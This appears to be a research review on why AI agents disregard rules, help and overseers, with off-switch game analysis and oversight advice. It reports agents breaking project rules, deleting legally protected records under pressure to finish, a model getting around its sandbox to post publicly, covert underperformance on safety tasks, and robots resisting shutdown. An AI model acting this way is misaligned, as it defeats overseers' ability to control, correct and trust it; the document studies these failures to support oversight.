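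Outcome rewards give an agent little reason to ask a question if a guess usually works, or to follow a rule that no test checks. This is consistent with the coding agents rarely asking questions, and with the small model learning to ask well once its reward depended on the quality of its questions. However, outcome rewards have also increased tool use where it improved the answers, so their effect depends on the training tasks. They don't explain the robots' behavior, because the robots learned from demonstrations.

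Agents sometimes fail to act on what they recognise. This happens in tool calls, if a probe really measures what a model recognises, and when agents write down the right number but then report the tool's false one. It was rare with planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues found that agents had planned to use the solution in at most 3.1% of the runs that left it unused, with the share varying by model and benchmark.

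The studies disagree about the role of overconfidence. Deng and colleagues blamed it for most of GPT-5's failures on incomplete questions, and the published version of *Feedback Friction* linked it to resistance to feedback, a link the first version did not make. But the models Kumaran and colleagues studied overreacted to advice that contradicted them, and agents that drop a correct calculation because a tool returned something else also look underconfident. Overconfidence probably explains why some agents don't ask for help, but not why agents in general neglect it.

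Rejection explains little of why agents ignored planted solutions, since they rarely stated a refusal and never voiced suspicion. Rejection became more common when models were warned to avoid unintended solutions. It still matters a great deal to an overseer, because an agent that has decided against an instruction will not start following it just because someone repeats it.

### Rules that agents don't look up

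The closest link between neglected help and broken rules comes from *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). They gave four coding agents 106 software problems from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Some projects ban them. Others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a critical step to a human.

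The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, not counting a file that the scaffold loads automatically. Of the 248 violations, 242 happened in runs where the agent never opened the policy. At first sight, this resembles the planted-solution result, except that the agents had a rule available instead of an answer.

If the agents broke the rules only because they hadn't read them, showing them the text should have fixed the problem. To test this, the researchers quoted the rule in the file that loads automatically. In another condition, they sent agents that had broken a rule one message naming the rule and asking for a correction. The ranges cover the four agents, and the last column counts only runs that received the message.

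| What the rule required | No help | Rule quoted | Corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

In the paper's results, only the direct message raised the rate of required checks to 90–100%, though its introduction credits reminders and quotations. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 4% of runs without help, in 8% with the rule quoted in its context, and in all 27 cases after one message. This closely resembles the behavior of gpt-oss-120b, which used a planted solution in 37% of runs unprompted and 95% when ordered to. Both agents could do what the text called for but mostly did it only when someone addressed them directly. The message about the checks also came after the agent had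 declared its work finished, so no other step competed with it.

GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it was told that the project didn't accept AI contributions and was asked to withdraw. Failure to find the rule can't explain this, because the agent had been told about it. The agent may have given its original task, fixing the problem, more authority than a ban that came from the project's files. The estimates for leaving a step to a human are based on only 9 or 10 runs per agent, which is too few to conclude much.

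*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested whether instructing agents to look for a project's policies would help. Across 500 coding tasks, the instructed agents searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. Putting the policies in the context raised compliance by an average of 8.75%. These results weigh against generalizing from the 95% figure, because an order to run one named file that finishes the task is easy to follow, while an order to look for rules adds work without advancing the task.

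Evidence from ordinary development is a little more encouraging. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in 268 projects. They wrote scripts to check whether each commit followed the instructions in the project's context file, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Where a script could check an instruction, the agents followed it more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or essentially never.

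Random forgetting would have produced more middling rates, so some instructions probably have a specific problem, such as vague wording or a conflict with the agent's habits. However, the study doesn't show whether the file changed what agents did, because it has no comparison with commits made without the file. An agent might have used the project's test framework anyway by copying the existing tests.

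### Orders not to do something

Agents seem to stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models work through a simulated server failure. Early on, the models read and acknowledged a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points.

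Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models for which Gamage had detailed data showed this difference. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected. Someone who monitored only the incident numbers would have concluded that the agent was still following its rules.

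Gamage attributes the lapses to diluted attention, meaning that earlier rules have less influence as the context grows. The experiment measured behaviour, not attention, so other explanations remain possible. For example, the model may be copying its earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number gives it another example to copy, but a reply without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the ban. After the first lapse, the context also contains a reply that breaks the ban. The contexts reached only about 35,000 tokens and the scaffold had not compacted them, so the rules were still there.

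Practical limits can fail in the same way. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product priced above $50. Eight turns later, it recommended headphones and gave their price as $349.

Other experiments found similar failures. Summaries of coding sessions dropped instructions about what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped feature requests. Robots moved every time they received an empty instruction, and coding agents almost never withdrew a banned contribution. The mechanisms differ, but training may contribute to several of these failures. If nearly every training task calls for an action, a model gets little practice at situations where the right response is to do nothing. This is a conjecture, but it matters for overseers because obeying a stop order means doing nothing.

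Chen's models followed prohibitions as long as the rules were in their context, and models follow some prohibitions even without a reminder. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for acts that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Training can evidently make a model keep to a limit that is no longer in its context, but it can't do this for a rule that a user has just made up.

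### Pressure to finish

Developers deliberately encourage agents to keep working until a task is complete. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested how this encouragement affects agents when they can't complete the task within the rules. In one of the three tasks, an agent had to bring a store of records below a size limit. Deleting everything the instructions allowed wasn't enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

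The researchers added a line telling the agent not to stop until it was done, and sent a reminder each time it tried to stop early, up to six times. Across four models, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. For the one commercial model, it rose from 0% to 27.1%.

This supports the idea that focusing on a goal can make an agent disregard a limit. But the added messages were also instructions, and they arrived repeatedly, while the rule appeared only in the task's documents. The orders conflicted, and an agent that deleted the protected records was arguably obeying the one it received more often. An overseer who writes "don't come back until it's finished" may be weakening every limit set elsewhere.

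### The case for a shared cause, and the case against

A model receives guidance as text in the same context as everything else, and that guidance often contradicts what the agent was about to do. If training teaches agents to look for what their plan needs and ignore the rest, they would probably overlook an inconvenient rule just as they overlook an unexpected file. The best evidence for this comes from the coding agents that ignored a quoted rule until someone pointed to it.

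However, developers train models heavily to follow instructions but not to read every file they come across. A ready-made solution also helped gpt-oss-120b more when it came from the user than when it appeared as the model's own first thought. The source of a text evidently matters, which is evidence against the view that guidance is just one more observation.

An agent can even neglect its surroundings because it gives too much weight to its instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex an instruction file that no longer matched the project's code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

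Agents also sometimes notice information in their environment and let it override the overseer. Lee and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which a model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The benchmark's documentation contained instructions to submit to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the documentation and got around its sandbox to do so.

The shared cause therefore probably explains part of why agents disregard an overseer. Agents seem to neglect standing rules that are far back in the context, or that apply only occasionally, in the same way they neglect a useful file. They follow short, direct messages about the current step more reliably, although they still fail to undo earlier work, and a message can arrive too late. This is only partly reassuring, because overseers rely on standing rules when they aren't watching.

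### The study that would settle it

If models neglect help and guidance for the same reason, models that are bad at using help should also be bad at following guidance. No published study appears to compare these two abilities across models.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing this. It describes the behaviour of 18 models in 23 respects, such as when an agent asks questions and how it handles conflicting requirements. Knowing how an agent behaved in one respect reduced the uncertainty about another by only 3.4% on average, which is mild evidence against a general trait of attentiveness. But the study compares behaviours run by run, and a common cause might still show up in the models' averages.

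*DeskCraft* (2026) compared channels for user input in desktop work, using Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4. Both models did best when a user gave a concrete correction, worse when a user interrupted the work, and worst when the model had to ask for missing information. A model that handles one channel well may therefore handle another badly, though the tasks also differed in difficulty.

A proper test would need at least four things:

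1. **The same text in different roles.** The researchers could run the same swap test with a sentence in a tool's output, a project file or a user's message.
2. **Both optional help and binding limits.** Some of the help should be wrong, so that an agent can't score well by obeying everything.
3. **A record of the exact context.** Otherwise, a rule that dropped out of a summary would count as one that the model ignored.
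4. **An adjustment for general ability and for model family.** Stronger models may do better at everything, and closely related models aren't independent evidence.

Adjusting for ability could change the answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared how well seven models followed required procedures with how often they got the right result, over 12 types of task, and found a correlation of about 0.60. Two unrelated kinds of uptake could therefore appear related just because capable models are better at both.

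A study of only a few models could also easily miss a moderate link. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that gave in to one user also tended to give in to a group, with a correlation of about 0.56 across 15 models. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.51 would have failed the usual test of statistical significance.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove a common cause. A better experiment would train a copy of a model to use unexpected help, then test whether it also follows its overseer's rules better than the original.

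### When disregard is calculated

An agent could also disregard an overseer because it has worked out that obeying isn't worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed when a rational robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

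Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A reliable human would allow the good action and veto the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains 6 by deferring because the veto tells it something it didn't know. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth

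0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13 (about 0.46), so the robot should defer even to a rather unreliable human.

The conclusion depends on the robot being unsure whether the action is good. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by deferring, so deferring gains it nothing even if the overseer is perfect, and costs it something if the overseer can err. The incentive to defer also shrinks when the robot is only nearly certain. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it should defer only to a human who is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. Overconfidence would thus weaken a calculating agent's reason to obey, but this argument doesn't cover an agent that merely fails to notice the overseer.

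Critics have questioned whether a robot should defer to people and whether it would. Milli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. They still favoured erring on the side of obedience, because this advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong idea of what people care about.

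*The Veto Variable* (2026) presents Ryan Carey's objection that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the human can resist correction even within this framework. In the example above, suppose the human is wrong 5% of the time but the robot believes the figure is 50%. Deferring is worth 6.35, but the robot calculates 0.5 and acts without waiting for the human. More correction would be the natural remedy, but the robot's mistaken belief leads it to reject correction.

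Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another weakness in their model, which assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about what is valuable. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. It also cites a proposal by Nayebi that doesn't rely on the robot's uncertainty about human preferences.

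The game also assumes that the robot registers every veto. Suppose the human is perfectly reliable, but the robot registers only a share u of the vetoes and acts when it misses one. Deferring is then worth

7 − 0.3 × (1 − u) × 20 = 1 + 6u.

If the robot misses half the vetoes, the value falls from 7 to 4, even though the robot has every reason to obey. If it must instead wait for explicit approval and registers only half the approvals, the value is slightly lower, at 3.5, but the robot never takes the action worth −20, because a missed message leaves it waiting. An overseer who cares most about avoiding disasters should prefer requiring approval.

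None of the experiments on ignored files, tools or feedback requires an agent to calculate like this. But agents do seem to depart from instructions for a reason in some cases. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. Repeating an instruction when it applies should help an agent that overlooked it, but an agent with a reason to depart from it may carry on or hide the departure better. If an overseer has confirmed that the instruction reached the agent, and a clear reminder brings no improvement, the overseer should start to suspect that the agent has such a reason.

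### What an overseer can do

A message shown as sent in a chat window may not have reached the model, because it may still be in the scaffold's queue. To let overseers check that their guidance arrived, a good scaffold would show when each message entered the model's context and whether each standing rule is still there after compaction.

Asking the agent to restate its limits in its own words also helps, especially before a risky step. The restatement shows whether "suggest deletions and wait" has turned into "delete old mail", and it puts the rule back into the recent context. Wang and colleagues noticed that some coding agents repeated a user's constraint as they worked, which carried it into later turns and may have helped preserve it through compaction.

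Restating a reason or a rule doesn't guarantee the agent will act on it. Lee and colleagues told agents to keep a written record of their actions and the basis for each decision. This cut rule-breaking from 27.1% to 2.1% for the commercial model. The small model gpt-oss-20b wrote its record in all 48 runs but broke the rules in 54.2% of them, the same rate as without the record. An overseer can't rely on agents' descriptions of their own habits either. Song and colleagues found that models correctly named their most common behaviour only about half the time.

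An agent's next action is better evidence of whether it obeyed than its reply. After a stop request, the overseer should check whether the agent makes another tool call, and after a correction, whether the old value is still in the form. Success at the task can hide a missed order. In a test from *HODAgent* (2026), a user told a robot guide to stop partway and wait. One of the two agents passed the task by reaching every destination, but failed a separate check of whether it had respected the interruption. Similarly, *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that an assistant that stops talking when the user interrupts hasn't necessarily cancelled the booking it was making.

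Agents seem to break rules less often when a user asks about their reasons than when the user offers general encouragement. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a scripted user replied whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. When the user said they trusted the agent and told it to keep going, the three open models broke a rule in 65.3% of runs. When the user instead asked, without hinting at the rule, whether the agent was confident in what it had just done and why, the rate was 41.7%. That is only about a third lower, and few people would have the patience to ask after every step.

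The scaffold or the surrounding system should enforce the limits that matter most. For example, if the system blocks an agent from deleting a record until a person approves, the agent doesn't have to remember to ask. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns written project rules into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the model only had the rules in its prompt.

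The stop control should work even if the model reads no further messages. It has to end the running command as well as the model's turn, and stop any other agents the model has started. Withdrawing the agent's access to email or files gives the overseer a second way to stop it. The overseer should test both methods during a harmless task, from the phone or computer they would use to stop the agent.
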